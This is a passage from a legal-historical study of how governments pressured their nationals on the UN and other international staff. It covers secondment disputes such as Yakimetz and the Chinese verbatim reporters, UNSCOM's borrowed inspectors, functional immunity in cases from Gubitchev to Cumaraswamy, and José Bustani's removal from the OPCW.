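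The American government had itself spent three decades sending executive heads its opinions about which Americans they should employ, but in Yakimetz's case it argued against the limits of secondment. It said that he had never been validly seconded when he joined in 1977, and that even if he had been, his resignation in February 1983 ended the arrangement. It also maintained that secondment carries no implied promise by the borrower not to hire the employee afterwards. This reasoning was sound under *Higgins*, because an employee who has given up the right to return to his old employer no longer has the main feature of secondment.

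On 27 May 1987 the International Court of Justice answered both questions against Yakimetz, the first unanimously and the second by eleven votes to three. *The Court gives its Advisory Opinion on an Application for Review* (1987), the Court's press summary of the opinion, shows that it did not find any legal bar to his employment. The judges thought the tribunal had implicitly decided that Pérez de Cuéllar was free to offer him a career post. But this gave Yakimetz only a right to be considered, and the tribunal had found that he had been considered.

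The Court would not reopen that finding. It said its task was to look for errors about the Charter, not to retry the case. The Assembly's resolution did not specify how the Secretary-General should consider a candidate, so the tribunal could accept his word without contradicting the Charter. The tribunal might have treated the statements to the press as evidence that Soviet consent had weighed more heavily than he admitted. The Court held that even if the tribunal was wrong not to do so, it had made no error about the Charter.

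Yakimetz also argued that the UN had ignored the Charter's requirement that merit be the "paramount consideration" in employing staff. The Court replied that "paramount" did not mean "sole", and that the Secretary-General could balance merit against other circumstances.

Another passage in the tribunal's judgement was more troubling for officials who fell out with their governments, because the tribunal had drawn "essential guidance" from a belief that staff who broke their ties with their home countries no longer met the conditions for UN employment. The Court traced this belief to remarks by some delegates in 1953 and noted that the Assembly had never adopted it in a resolution. The Court still found no error of Charter law, because the tribunal had not treated a change of nationality as more important than merit.

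#### The dissents

Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, thought it fanciful to claim that Yakimetz had received consideration. The UN had told Yakimetz in its letter of December 1983 that his name could not go forward because his contract was based on a secondment. It had also never replied to his new application of January 1984. Schwebel found it hard to believe that the UN was considering him for a career appointment while barring him from its cafeteria. In Schwebel's view, the Secretary-General had let the Soviet government make a decision that the Charter assigned to the Secretary-General.

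Pérez de Cuéllar had offered no evidence of how or why he reached his decision, and the British judge, Robert Jennings, considered that taking his word for it was "subversive of a system of judicial control". The evidence that did exist went against Pérez de Cuéllar's account. Jens Evensen of Norway added that Yakimetz's superior had recommended him for a career post without reservation, and that the tribunal had wrongly treated government consent as a paramount consideration.

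The dissenters had the better case on the facts. The majority barely defended the UN's treatment of Yakimetz and conceded that the tribunal should have set out its conclusions more clearly. The majority based its answer on the limits of its own power of review. As a result, an executive head who deferred to a government could protect himself by saying he had considered everything, as long as the tribunal did not ask for evidence.

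### Three Chinese verbatim reporters

Three years later the UN's tribunal did ask that question, in the case of Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, Chinese verbatim reporters who wrote up the full record of UN meetings. They had trained on a UN-supported course at the Beijing Institute of Foreign Languages, passed the UN's competitive examination in 1984 and joined the staff that September on five-year contracts. Each letter of appointment stated, as Yakimetz's had, that the official was on secondment from his government. Their performance ratings were "very good" or better, and all three were promoted in 1986.

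According to the UN Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482*, as the contracts of Qiu, Yao and Zhou neared their end, their department recommended them for probationary appointments, the usual first step to a career. It recommended Qiu, Yao and four other Chinese verbatim reporters on 1 May 1989, and Zhou on 26 June. The personnel office never passed these recommendations to the boards that decided such matters. On 10 August a personnel officer wrote by hand on one of the recommendations that the department now wanted to ask China for a two-year extension instead.

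The Chinese mission consented only until 31 December and said that it would name successors. Since May, its staff had also been telephoning a senior UN personnel official and seeking him out in conference rooms. In these conversations, which nobody at the UN documented, they repeated that the Chinese language services should keep their rotation system, with Chinese staff going home after a term and others replacing them.

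By then the three men had quarrelled with their government over their salaries. They wrote to Pérez de Cuéllar that the mission had repeatedly demanded the money and that they had refused. They said their refusal was why China would not let them stay on, although it was letting three colleagues recruited at the same time do so. Qiu and Yao had also joined protests against the government's treatment of the student demonstrations in Beijing, which the army had crushed in June 1989. All three told the UN that they were afraid to return.

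In October 1989 they asked for career appointments, citing the same resolution Yakimetz had cited, and in November they wrote to the Chinese authorities to resign from any government post they might hold. Yao wrote that he did not know of any institution to which he belonged. On 12 December the UN told them it could not offer new appointments and gave them one more month. Their jobs ended on 31 January 1990, and so did their right to stay in the United States, unless the immigration service allowed more time.

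#### No genuine secondment

The UN argued, as it had successfully against Yakimetz, that the men were on loan, so renewing their appointments required China's consent, which China had refused. The tribunal asked for evidence of the loan. The UN could produce no agreement with China, no document setting out the conditions and no description of the jobs to which the men would return. Nobody had shown the men any such papers either.

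Before the course, Qiu had been a schoolteacher and then an employee of a state export company, which he left in 1978. Yao had last worked for an agricultural college in Shanghai. Zhou had gone straight from university to the institute and had never had a job, so it is hard to see what post the government could have been holding open for him. Students entering the course signed an agreement to work for the UN for at least five years if it hired them. The terms that the judgement reproduces include no promise of work in China afterwards.

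The tribunal applied *Higgins* and *Levcik* and concluded that the three staff members had never been on genuine secondment. "Secondment is an objective situation," it wrote, and neither the UN, the government nor the staff could invoke a secondment that did not exist. The Secretary-General should therefore not have asked China's permission to renew the contracts or complied with its answer, and his refusal to renew them was incompatible with Article 100.

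This disposed of the fixed-term contracts. The claim to career appointments was separate, because the Secretary-General had discretion there whether or not anyone had been seconded. In a letter of 15 January 1990 the UN had given three reasons for refusing them, and the tribunal tested each against the evidence:

- Chinese delegates, the main users of the service, needed confidence that staff would report their statements fairly. Nobody had complained about the three men's work, even during 1989.
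- Political animosity among the staff would disrupt the service. The UN could point to no incident, and the tribunal held that it was punishing the men for misconduct they might commit in future.
- Ending the rotation would endanger the training course in Beijing and make recruitment very difficult. The tribunal found no evidence of any such threat and called the fear "pure speculation". If the danger had been real, the department would hardly have recommended six Chinese reporters for permanent careers in May.

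The tribunal did not forbid rotation. It thought the system could serve both the UN and China by training linguists who later went home, provided that it used proper secondments and did not rule out career appointments. It also accepted that the Secretary-General may consult governments about appointments, but in this case he had adopted the Chinese mission's position as his own.

#### The remedy

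On 25 May 1990 the tribunal ordered the UN to give the three men career appointments from 1 February. As in 1953, the Secretary-General could choose to pay compensation instead, and he had 30 days to decide. The tribunal set the compensation at three years' net base salary for each man, a year more than the normal maximum. It justified the extra year by citing their excellent records, their reasonable hope of a career and the distress that the UN's changes of mind had caused them.

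The applicants recovered none of the salary they had surrendered. They wanted the UN to refund it from the fund it used to even out the taxes that staff paid to their governments. The tribunal would not hear this claim because they had not raised it with the Secretary-General until March 1990, after starting their case, and he had not yet decided it. The tribunal did not rule on the mission's demands, which were the clearest breach of the staff's independence in the affair.

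Jerome Ackerman, one of the three judges, added a declaration. He believed the UN had also denied the men a fair procedure. He found it "regrettable, to put it mildly" that the affair could even appear to be connected with their humanitarian pleas.

The cases allow a government's wishes to count towards the renewal of a contract only where there is a real secondment. The terms must be in writing, the official must know and accept them, and he must have a job to go back to. An executive head who defers to a government when these conditions are not met acts unlawfully. Even under a valid secondment, the organization may offer the official a career appointment, although he cannot insist on one.

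The rule protected officials whose governments had been careless. But a government that gave its nationals real posts and proper paperwork would satisfy the rule and gain a lawful say over how long they stayed. The validity of a secondment was still in dispute in 1994, when the tribunal decided *Rebizov*. According to the United Nations, the issues in that case included an official's right to have the organization judge an extension solely on objective grounds.

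### Posts reserved for one nationality

A tribunal could rule on one official's contract, but much of a government's hold came from knowing that another of its nationals would succeed him. UN staff called a post that passed continuously between nationals of the same state an "exclusive preserve". Several influential countries, including the United States, had such posts. The Soviet Union claimed the widest range of them and gave the Secretary-General a very short list of candidates for each.

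The Soviet position began to change under Mikhail Gorbachev. In June 1988 the *New York Times* reported that Moscow was ready to let its citizens join the UN on a long-term basis, which Soviet delegates had opposed for decades. In October 1990 a deputy foreign minister, V. M. Nikiforov, addressed the Assembly's budget committee on staffing. Permanent contracts would have removed one of the main things that the system described by American intelligence in 1985 depended on.

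The number of Soviet career officials rose slowly. *"Exclusive Preserves" and the New Soviet Policy Toward the UN Secretariat* (1991), a comment in an American law journal, counted five among the 190 Soviet nationals in posts subject to geographical distribution in June 1990. Three of the five were Ukrainian or Byelorussian. By the end of the year there were nine out of 194. Moscow was still submitting short lists for the posts it regarded as its own, and the Secretary-General still did not advertise those posts, although he advertised posts below the level of director that other countries claimed.

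Opponents of reserved posts pressed their case in both the Assembly and the tribunal. The Assembly kept condemning such posts while reaffirming its 1980 resolution on replacements each year. In November 1990 Abdou Ciss, the UN's head of personnel, defended replacement by arguing that some countries would otherwise be under-represented. This defence was somewhat circular. The Soviet Union had its fair share of posts by 1990, but that share would have fallen whenever contracts expired, because Moscow had insisted on short contracts. Career appointments would have maintained its share without reserving posts.

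The tribunal addressed the practice in several judgements, from *Estabial* in 1983 to *Dauchy* in November 1990. It repeatedly told the UN to advertise director-level vacancies so that existing staff could compete for them, but the UN was still disregarding this instruction in 1991. A tribunal cannot easily stop a Secretary-General from accepting governments' nominees, though it can compensate an official who loses a promotion to one.

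Secondment remained common. In 1990, about 500 of the UN's professional staff were on loan from their governments, about 430 of them from seven countries. Soviet policy mattered less after the Soviet Union ceased to exist in December 1991. By then the Security Council had created a new body whose work depended almost wholly on people lent by governments.

### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. UNSCOM needed people at short notice who had worked with nerve agents or missile engines, and a few governments employed most of them. It also had little money of its own, so governments lent it experts and usually went on paying them. Many inspectors spent a few weeks in Iraq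 and then returned to defence ministries, weapons laboratories or, in some cases, intelligence agencies. The United States also lent a U-2 surveillance aircraft with American pilots.

These loans were open, and the inspectors had jobs to go back to, so the arrangement was much closer to the tribunal's idea of secondment than the Chinese reporters' contracts had been. But this did not make the inspectors independent. The legal definition protected officials from being loaned without their consent, but it did not protect an organization whose borrowed staff were content to serve two employers.

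Iraqi officials moved documents and equipment ahead of UNSCOM's inspections, and by the mid-1990s the inspectors were listening to Iraqi security forces' radio traffic to learn how. They could not build the listening equipment or break the codes themselves, so they relied on American, British and Israeli intelligence agencies. Scott Ritter, a former American Marine officer who led many of the inspections and resigned in August 1998, said that the United States took over the eavesdropping that year and shared little of what it learned.

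In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used this work for its own purposes. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM eavesdrop, but said they had done so to support the inspections. In March the *Post* described a second operation, which UNSCOM's leaders had not approved. American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who then ran UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone.

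The cooperation on eavesdropping is well established, because both sides admitted it. The evidence for the hidden antennas is detailed but comes mainly from unnamed officials and documents that the newspaper described. It is less certain how much the information helped American and British forces choose targets when they bombed Iraq in December 1998. No one has shown how many inspectors were reporting to intelligence agencies. Iraq had called UNSCOM a nest of spies for years, often to excuse its obstruction, and the disclosures made that charge much harder to dismiss. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and UNSCOM never returned.

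In 1997 the General Assembly began phasing out most of the personnel whom governments provided free to the Secretariat, after developing countries complained that rich states were filling the peacekeeping department with their own officers. On 17 December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The resolution required UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants subject to Article 100, drawn from the broadest possible geographical base. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained.

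Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer who had led the IAEA for 16 years, took charge of UNMOVIC, the UN's weapons inspection body for Iraq, in March 2000. He hired staff on UN contracts and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue, so no government controlled their salaries. He welcomed intelligence from governments but insisted on giving none in return, as a panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim had recommended.

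UNMOVIC did not completely separate its inspectors from their governments. Iraq did not admit them until November 2002, and UNMOVIC could not keep hundreds of specialists on staff until then. Instead, it trained a roster of people who stayed in their regular jobs, many of them with governments, and took short UN contracts when it called them. While they were in Iraq, the UN paid them and they owed it their loyalty, but many would soon be working for a ministry again.

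The change also left UNMOVIC with less experienced inspectors. UNSCOM's best inspectors had spent years learning how Iraq's programmes worked and how its officials hid things. Some moved to the new body, but governments could no longer assign them, and a weapons scientist with a secure post at home had little reason to give it up for a temporary contract in New York. UNMOVIC spent much of its first two years recruiting and training people, many of whom had never seen an Iraqi weapons site. Ritter and other UNSCOM veterans, who had a stake in the comparison, doubted that newcomers could match the old teams, but nobody measured the difference.

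UNMOVIC could still bring in outside experts for a particular question. In February 2003 it asked a panel of missile experts from several countries whether Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres. They concluded that it could, and UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of dozens of the missiles before it withdrew in March. A panel answering one technical question gives a government far fewer opportunities to use its nationals than a team that travels around Iraq for months with radio equipment.

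The American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so UNMOVIC had not missed any. But this was an easy test of less experienced inspectors, because Iraq had little left to hide. UNSCOM faced a much harder test in the early 1990s, when Iraq was concealing a biological weapons programme.

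## Arrest by the home state, immunity and waiver, 1946–2003

UNMOVIC paid its own inspectors, so no ministry could stop their salaries. But any government could still arrest one of its nationals on an international staff when he came home on leave. The main legal limit on that power comes from the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946), which the General Assembly approved in February 1946. It set out in detail the immunities that Article 105 of the Charter had provided for in general terms.

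### Who has immunity, and from what

Under Section 17 of the Convention, the Secretary-General specifies which categories of staff it covers and must give governments the names of those included. In December 1946 the Assembly approved a list that covered all staff, from secretaries to directors, except those recruited locally and paid by the hour. Most of those excluded are citizens of the country where they work, so the Convention gives the least protection to some of the staff who live permanently within reach of their own government's police.

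Section 18 gives officials functional immunity, which protects them from lawsuits, prosecutions and orders to testify over their official words and acts.

Section 18 does not mention arrest. Section 22 grants immunity from arrest and detention, but only to "experts on missions", people who carry out a task for the UN without joining its staff. This immunity lasts as long as the mission. The experts' papers are also inviolable. Under the text, a professor who spends a month writing a UN report therefore has better protection from the police than an official with twenty years' service. The drafting records do not explain why the Assembly's lawyers added the article on experts, and the mismatch may have been an oversight.

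The police can arrest an ordinary official over his private conduct without breaching the Convention. Disputes begin when a government says an arrest concerns private conduct and the organization suspects it concerns the official's work.

### Immunity against one's own state

Section 15 of the Convention states that a country's delegates have no immunity against that country. This is sensible because a delegate speaks for his government, which must be able to control him. The articles on officials and experts contain no such exception, so they bind an official's own state unless it made a reservation (a statement, made on joining a treaty, that excludes or changes one of its terms).

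| What officials receive | How far it binds the official's own state |
|---|---|
| Immunity for official words and acts | Fully, unless the state made a reservation |
| No tax on UN salaries | Fully, but several states, including Canada and the United States, made reservations for their nationals |
| No compulsory national service | Fully, but several states, including Thailand and the United States, made reservations |
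| Freedom from immigration restrictions and alien registration | Of little use at home, since these rules apply to foreigners; it does not clearly stop a state from refusing to let a citizen leave |
| Help with repatriation in a crisis, currency facilities and duty-free import of furniture | Of little use at home |
| Diplomatic immunity for the Secretary-General and Assistant Secretaries-General | Open to dispute, because diplomatic law generally gives a state's own nationals immunity only for official acts |

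The clause on national service is good evidence that the drafters meant to bind the home state. Countries mostly conscript their own citizens, so the clause would have little purpose if it bound only foreign governments. The UN's staff rules accordingly treat nationals of states that have joined the Convention as immune from service in their own countries' forces. For nationals of other states, the rules require the Secretary-General, rather than the employee, to ask for an exemption or a delay. If the government insists, the UN can put the employee on unpaid leave until he finishes his service.

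A government could use a military call-up to remove an unwelcome official without accusing him of anything. The call-up would also put him under military orders, which he could not obey without breaking his oath. The states that made reservations on this point therefore kept a useful means of pressure, though most were probably concerned with fairness to other conscripts.

The United States did not join the Convention until 1970. Until then, officials in New York relied on the Charter and on an American statute, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. Section 7(b) of the Act protects employees of international organizations from lawsuits and legal process over official acts, unless the organization waives the immunity, and it makes no exception for American citizens. However, the Act covers only employees whom the organization has reported to the Secretary of State and the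 Secretary has accepted. Under the Convention, governments receive the names of protected staff but cannot reject any. When the United States joined, it reserved the right to tax and conscript its own nationals and permanent residents, but the reservation left their immunity for official acts intact.

Taxing nationals also gives a home government a reason to examine their affairs every year. The UN reimburses its American staff for their income tax so that their take-home pay matches their colleagues'. In a 1980s case described by the United Nations, the Secretary-General dismissed an official who had sent the organization tax returns that differed from those he filed with the federal and New York authorities. The official said that his wife had handled the returns, but the tribunal upheld the dismissal, holding that an official cannot pass responsibility for his tax certificates to anyone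 else. The organization was protecting its own money, but a government looking for an offence to charge might well start with the same tax returns.

### How waiver works

Because immunity exists to serve the United Nations and not the official, Section 20 gives the Secretary-General both the right and the duty to waive it when, in his opinion, it "would impede the course of justice" and he can lift it without harming the UN's interests. A request for waiver normally raises these questions in order:

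1. Did the official do the thing in an official capacity? The organization's lawyers need the facts of the charge and the official's own account to decide. If he acted privately, he has no immunity and the organization has nothing to waive.
2. If the act was official, would immunity stand in the way of justice? It might not, for instance, if the organization can discipline him itself or pay a victim compensation.
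3. Would waiver harm the organization? A trial might expose confidential files, or discourage other officials from doing similar work.

The Secretary-General may also waive immunity in part, for example by letting an official testify on some subjects but not others. The Security Council decides whether to waive the Secretary-General's own immunity, and any permanent member could veto a waiver.

The duty to waive immunity is justified, since an official who takes bribes or assaults someone should not escape trial because of his employer. Section 21 also obliges the UN to help national authorities administer justice, and Section 29 requires it to provide a way to settle disputes involving an official whose immunity has not been waived.

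These provisions give the home government no special role. Like any other state, it can ask the Secretary-General to waive an official's immunity, and he may refuse. If he does, the home government can often still put pressure on the official through his family, property or passport, whereas another government may have to wait for the official to visit.

### Two American prosecutions

The first well-known test of functional immunity was a spy case. On 4 March 1949, FBI agents in Manhattan arrested Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet engineer on the UN staff, together with Judith Coplon, a US Justice Department analyst who was carrying extracts from secret FBI reports. Espionage was not part of his job at the UN. The UN did not claim immunity for him, so Secretary-General Trygve Lie had none to waive.

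Gubitchev instead claimed to be a diplomat. He had entered the United States with a Soviet diplomatic passport and the rank of third secretary. The Soviet government supported his claim, in effect arguing that a man who had sworn to serve only the UN still represented the Soviet Union. The trial judge rejected the argument, and in March 1950 a jury convicted both defendants. The judge sentenced Gubitchev to fifteen years but suspended the sentence on condition that he leave the country.

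The court assumed that an American judge could decide whether Gubitchev's conduct was official. This did little harm in his case, because the UN agreed with the court's conclusion and the evidence came out at a public trial. But a government can also easily charge its own national with spying, since an official who talks freely with foreign colleagues will eventually mention something that his government considers secret.

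Mary Jane Keeney's case tested whether an international official's immunity applied against the official's own government. Keeney, an American who had worked for the UN, appeared before the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, which asked her whether anyone in the State Department had helped her get the job. She replied that the Charter and the staff rules prevented her from answering. She then asked the secretariat to rule on what she could say and, within the limits of its ruling, told the senators in effect that she knew of no such help. Prosecutors charged her with contempt of Congress for her earlier refusal to answer.

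In March 1953, Judge Alexander Holtzoff of the United States District Court for the District of Columbia explained his ruling against Mary Jane Keeney in *United States v. Keeney* (1953) at unusual length because he considered the questions important and new. A jury convicted her. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial in *Mary Jane Keeney, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (1954), but the three judges disagreed about her privilege.

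Judge Edgerton would have protected her completely. The staff rules required "the utmost discretion" about official business, which included the reasons for an appointment. He thought even "I don't know" would have revealed that her superiors had not told her. If Congress could force staff to name their sponsors, he argued, officials might adjust their work to avoid embarrassing those sponsors. He conceded that the spirit of the 1945 Act covered her silence more clearly than its wording did.

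Judge Danaher called Keeney's position "sophistry". The Act covers legal process about official acts, and nobody had sued or prosecuted her over anything she did for the UN. She had later testified that the UN never told its staff whom it had asked for references, so she had no official secret to keep. If a friend in the State Department had told her privately that he had recommended her, she had to say so.

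Judge Prettyman's opinion fell between the other judges' and decided the privilege question. He concluded that anything Keeney knew from UN files was privileged under the Charter and the staff rules, and that she could not lawfully reveal it, but that the privilege did not cover what she had learned elsewhere.

This limit seems right. It kept the UN's files from Congress even though Keeney was American, and she did not have to show that answering would harm anyone. But it would not have helped the witnesses whom senators asked about their Communist Party membership, because that information did not come from the UN.

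All three judges agreed that the trial had been unfair, because the jury heard evidence meant only for the judge. The prosecution had offered it to show that the senators' question was relevant to their inquiry, and it included claims that Keeney had attended Communist meetings in San Francisco and was friendly with alleged Soviet agents. Decoded Soviet cables that the American government published in the 1990s do mention Keeney and her husband as contacts of Soviet intelligence, so she may have had divided loyalties even if her claim to protect the organization's files was sound.

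### Alicja Wesołowska's arrest in Warsaw

In August 1979 Poland arrested Alicja Wesołowska, a Polish secretary on the UN's staff in New York. She had stopped in Warsaw to see her family on the way to a new UN post in Mongolia. The authorities accused her of spying for a Western country. In March 1980 a military court tried her in closed session and sentenced her to seven years in prison.

Poland had joined the Convention without a reservation about its own nationals, so Wesołowska had immunity for her official acts. But the UN could not find out whether the charges concerned them, because the Polish government would not let UN representatives visit her or attend the trial. The government could therefore get around her immunity by calling her conduct espionage, as the Americans had with Gubitchev, and keeping the evidence secret.

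She may have passed information to a foreign intelligence service, but the UN's complaint did not depend on her innocence. The Secretary-General cannot decide whether an act was official, or whether to waive immunity for it, if he knows nothing about it. Poland had therefore taken the decision away from him without having to dispute his right to make it.

Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim appealed to the Polish government, and UN staff campaigned for her, but she remained in prison until 1984. The UN could not obtain a binding ruling because Poland had made a reservation to Section 30 of the Convention, which refers disputes about the treaty to the International Court of Justice.

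The UN responded with instructions in December 1982, under which it claims the right to visit any detained official, to learn the charges and the main facts behind them, to help find a lawyer and to appear in court to defend its own interests. It claims these rights even when an official's own government makes the arrest. This is a reasonable reading of the Convention, since waiver cannot work without these rights. But the Convention does not state them, and a government can cite that omission to refuse the UN access to a prison.

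Javier Pérez de Cuéllar told the Assembly's budget committee in 1986 that officials did not necessarily need a permanent contract to be independent. According to the United Nations' summary, he thought an official would stay independent as long as he knew the organization would protect him from interference, prosecution, imprisonment and death. Wesołowska's colleagues had reason to doubt that protection, because the organization had protested for four years and the Polish government had released her only when it chose to.

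### Dumitru Mazilu, kept at home

Romania stopped Dumitru Mazilu from leaving the country without arresting him. In March 1984 the UN Commission on Human Rights had elected him, on Romania's nomination, to the Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities, an expert body. In August 1985 the Sub-Commission asked him for a report on human rights and young people. When it met in Geneva in August 1987, he was absent and it had not received the report. According to the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 15 December 1989* (1989), the Romanian mission said he was in hospital after a heart attack.

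In letters that reached the UN around the turn of the year, Mazilu gave a different account. He wrote that he had not received the material the UN had been sending him. He had been in hospital twice but was willing to work in Geneva, and the authorities would not give him a travel permit. He also wrote that they had forced him to retire from his government posts, although Romania later maintained that he had asked to retire because of his health. In February 1988 a group from the foreign ministry asked him to give up the report voluntarily. He refused, and complained of strong pressure on himself and his family.

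Romania also tried to replace Mazilu. His term on the Sub-Commission had expired at the end of 1987, and Romania's next nominee, Ion Diaconu, won a seat and offered to write the report. The UN replied that only the Sub-Commission or a higher body could reassign the report. The Sub-Commission cabled Mazilu an invitation in August 1988, but the telegrams never reached him, and the UN's information office in Bucharest could not find him. The Romanian chargé d'affaires in New York told the UN that the case was an internal matter between a citizen and his government, and said he would not allow a visit.

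#### Romania's legal argument

In a January 1989 memorandum, Romania argued that someone who wrote an occasional report was not an expert on a mission. Even if he were, Romania said, his immunity would begin only when he set out on a journey for the UN, and would apply only in the countries he visited or crossed. At home, it argued, he could claim protection at most for what he actually said or did in connection with his mission.

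Under Romania's interpretation, a government could prevent its national's immunity from ever beginning by refusing him permission to leave, which was the situation Mazilu faced.

The UN's Economic and Social Council asked the International Court for an advisory opinion in May 1989, by 24 votes to 8, with 19 abstentions. Romania objected that its reservation to Section 30, which resembled Poland's, prevented the Court from giving one. The Court disagreed because the Council had relied on its general power under the Charter to ask for legal advice, not on Section 30, and no single state can block such a request. Because the request was not made under Section 30, Romania did not have to accept the opinion as binding.

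#### The Court's answer

On 15 December 1989 the Court advised unanimously that Section 22 applied to Mazilu. It reasoned that the word "mission" had once implied a journey but had long since come to mean any task given to a person. The section was meant to keep experts independent, and an expert who does not travel needs independence too. Romania could not end Mazilu's status by declaring him ill, because the UN had the right to decide whether to keep him.

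The Court then considered whether an expert could invoke immunity against his own state. It noted that Section 15 excluded this for delegates, while the articles on officials and experts had no comparable rule. The drafters had given officials and experts their privileges to make them independent, and every state, including their own, had to respect that independence. The Court also pointed to reservations that some countries had made about their own nationals: Canada, Laos, Nepal, Thailand, Turkey and the United States for officials, and Mexico and the United States for experts. These countries would have had little reason to make reservations if the Convention did not protect people against their own governments.

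The opinion concerned an expert, but this part of the reasoning applies equally to officials, and it remains the clearest judicial statement that functional immunity binds the home state. The Court said much less about what Romania had to do, because the Council had asked only whether Section 22 applied. The UN's lawyers confirmed that they were not asking which privileges Mazilu had or whether Romania had violated them. The Court therefore did not order or advise Romania to give him a passport.

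Mazilu had finished the report anyway. He sent it to Geneva in instalments "through various channels", and the UN circulated it in July 1989. Romania responded that since his illness he had lacked the intellectual capacity to write it. The opinion had no time to take effect, because protests against Nicolae Ceaușescu's government began in Timișoara the day after the Court delivered it. Within two weeks the government had fallen, and Mazilu was briefly among the country's new leaders.

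### Param Cumaraswamy, sued at home

Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was sued by private companies rather than arrested. In 1994 the Commission on Human Rights appointed him to investigate threats to the independence of judges and lawyers around the world. The following year he gave an interview to *International Commercial Litigation*, a British magazine that also circulated in Malaysia. He said that someone quite obviously seemed to have picked the judge in one Malaysian case, but that he was still investigating.

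Two companies sued him for defamation in Kuala Lumpur in December 1996. Three more lawsuits in 1997 sought a total of 220 million Malaysian dollars (about US$88 million). The International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999) describes how Malaysia handled his claim to immunity.

The UN's lawyers concluded that Cumaraswamy had been speaking as a UN investigator and asked Malaysia to tell its courts. In March 1997 Secretary-General Kofi Annan issued a formal note confirming this. Five days later the Malaysian foreign minister filed a certificate with the trial court stating that Cumaraswamy had immunity "only" for words and acts in the course of his mission. The certificate did not mention Annan's note. It summarized the law accurately but left the judge to decide whether the interview qualified. The UN had objected to the draft,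 but the minister refused to change it.

The judge found that Annan's note was merely an opinion with little value as evidence, and that the minister's certificate was too bland to settle anything. She ordered Cumaraswamy to file a defence and pay costs. Malaysia's highest court refused him permission to appeal in February 1998, calling him "an unpaid, part-time provider of information". That summer he received bills totalling about US$215,000 for the other side's costs in two courts.

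#### How much weight the Secretary-General's finding carries

Unlike Romania, Malaysia had accepted Section 30 in full, so the parties had to treat the Court's opinion as decisive. The UN wanted the Court to declare that only the Secretary-General could determine whether an act was official. National courts would then be unable to question his finding, and a state that disagreed could only take the matter to the Court. Malaysia denied that he had this exclusive authority.

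If national courts decide whether an official's act was part of his duties, judges in his own country may rule under pressure from the government he has offended. If the Secretary-General alone decides, he can shield his staff from the courts by calling anything they do official, and victims of a real wrong must then rely on whatever settlement the UN offers.

The Court did not rule on exclusive authority, because the Economic and Social Council's broader question did not mention it. In its opinion of 29 April 1999, the Court said that once the Secretary-General concludes that an act was official, national courts must presume that he is right and may depart from his finding only "for the most compelling reasons". The government must pass the finding on to its courts, which must decide on immunity before anything else, because a defendant who has to fight the whole case first has lost most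 of the benefit of immunity.

The judges voted 14 to 1 that Cumaraswamy had immunity and that the Malaysian courts should have dealt with that question at the outset. They voted 13 to 2 that the government should have told its courts about Annan's finding. They agreed unanimously that he should not have to pay any of the costs.

The Court checked for itself whether Annan's finding was correct before reaching these conclusions. It noted that UN investigators commonly spoke to the press, that the magazine had identified Cumaraswamy by his UN title, and that the Commission had extended his mandate after learning of the lawsuits. This suggests that such a finding needs some evidence. If a Secretary-General declared without evidence that an embezzler had acted officially, a court would probably find compelling reasons to disagree.

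The opinion did not define those reasons. A home government that wants to try an official for espionage could argue that national security is one, and its own judges would be the first to consider the argument. The UN could challenge their decision in The Hague afterwards, but Cumaraswamy's case took more than two years to get there. In 2000, nearly five years after the interview, a judge in Kuala Lumpur accepted the opinion as binding and dismissed one of the lawsuits.

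Even so, the ruling considerably improved the position of officials. The Court held Malaysia's government responsible for withholding a document from its courts, for letting private lawsuits proceed, and for what its independent judges had done, even though the government itself had sued no one. A government can no longer plausibly claim to be uninvolved when its nationals face ruinous claims at home over their international work.

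### José Bustani and the executive head's own position

Cumaraswamy had a Secretary-General who was willing to assert his immunity against a member government for three years. Since the executive head decides on immunity, a government that wants its national handed over may find it easier to press the executive head than to argue the law. The removal of José Bustani is the best test so far of what protects an executive head whom a powerful member wants to oust, although it did not involve waiver.

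Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in May 1997. The OPCW, in The Hague, inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. In May 2000 its members renewed his appointment by acclamation for four more years, to May 2005. On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign.

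The American government accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy, negligence and destroying staff morale. Bustani and his supporters believed it objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty banning chemical weapons, since membership would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war. Both reasons may have played a part. Some members had doubts about his management, though they had re-elected him less than two years earlier. No independent body tested the accusations.

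Stanič (2004), in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, gives the rules for the two votes on Bustani. In March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council, where it needed the support of two-thirds of all members. It failed, with 17 in favour, 5 against and 18 abstaining. The United States then obtained a special session of the full membership, where a decision needed only two-thirds of those present and voting, and abstentions did not count. On 22 April the members dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so slightly fewer than half of the states that took part had voted to remove him.

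Immunity was irrelevant because nobody was prosecuting Bustani. He complained to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which heard cases from the OPCW's staff. He argued, among other things, that members had acted under an American threat to withhold contributions. The OPCW replied that a Director-General was not a staff member, that his dismissal was a political decision no tribunal could review, and that he could have tried negotiation or arbitration.

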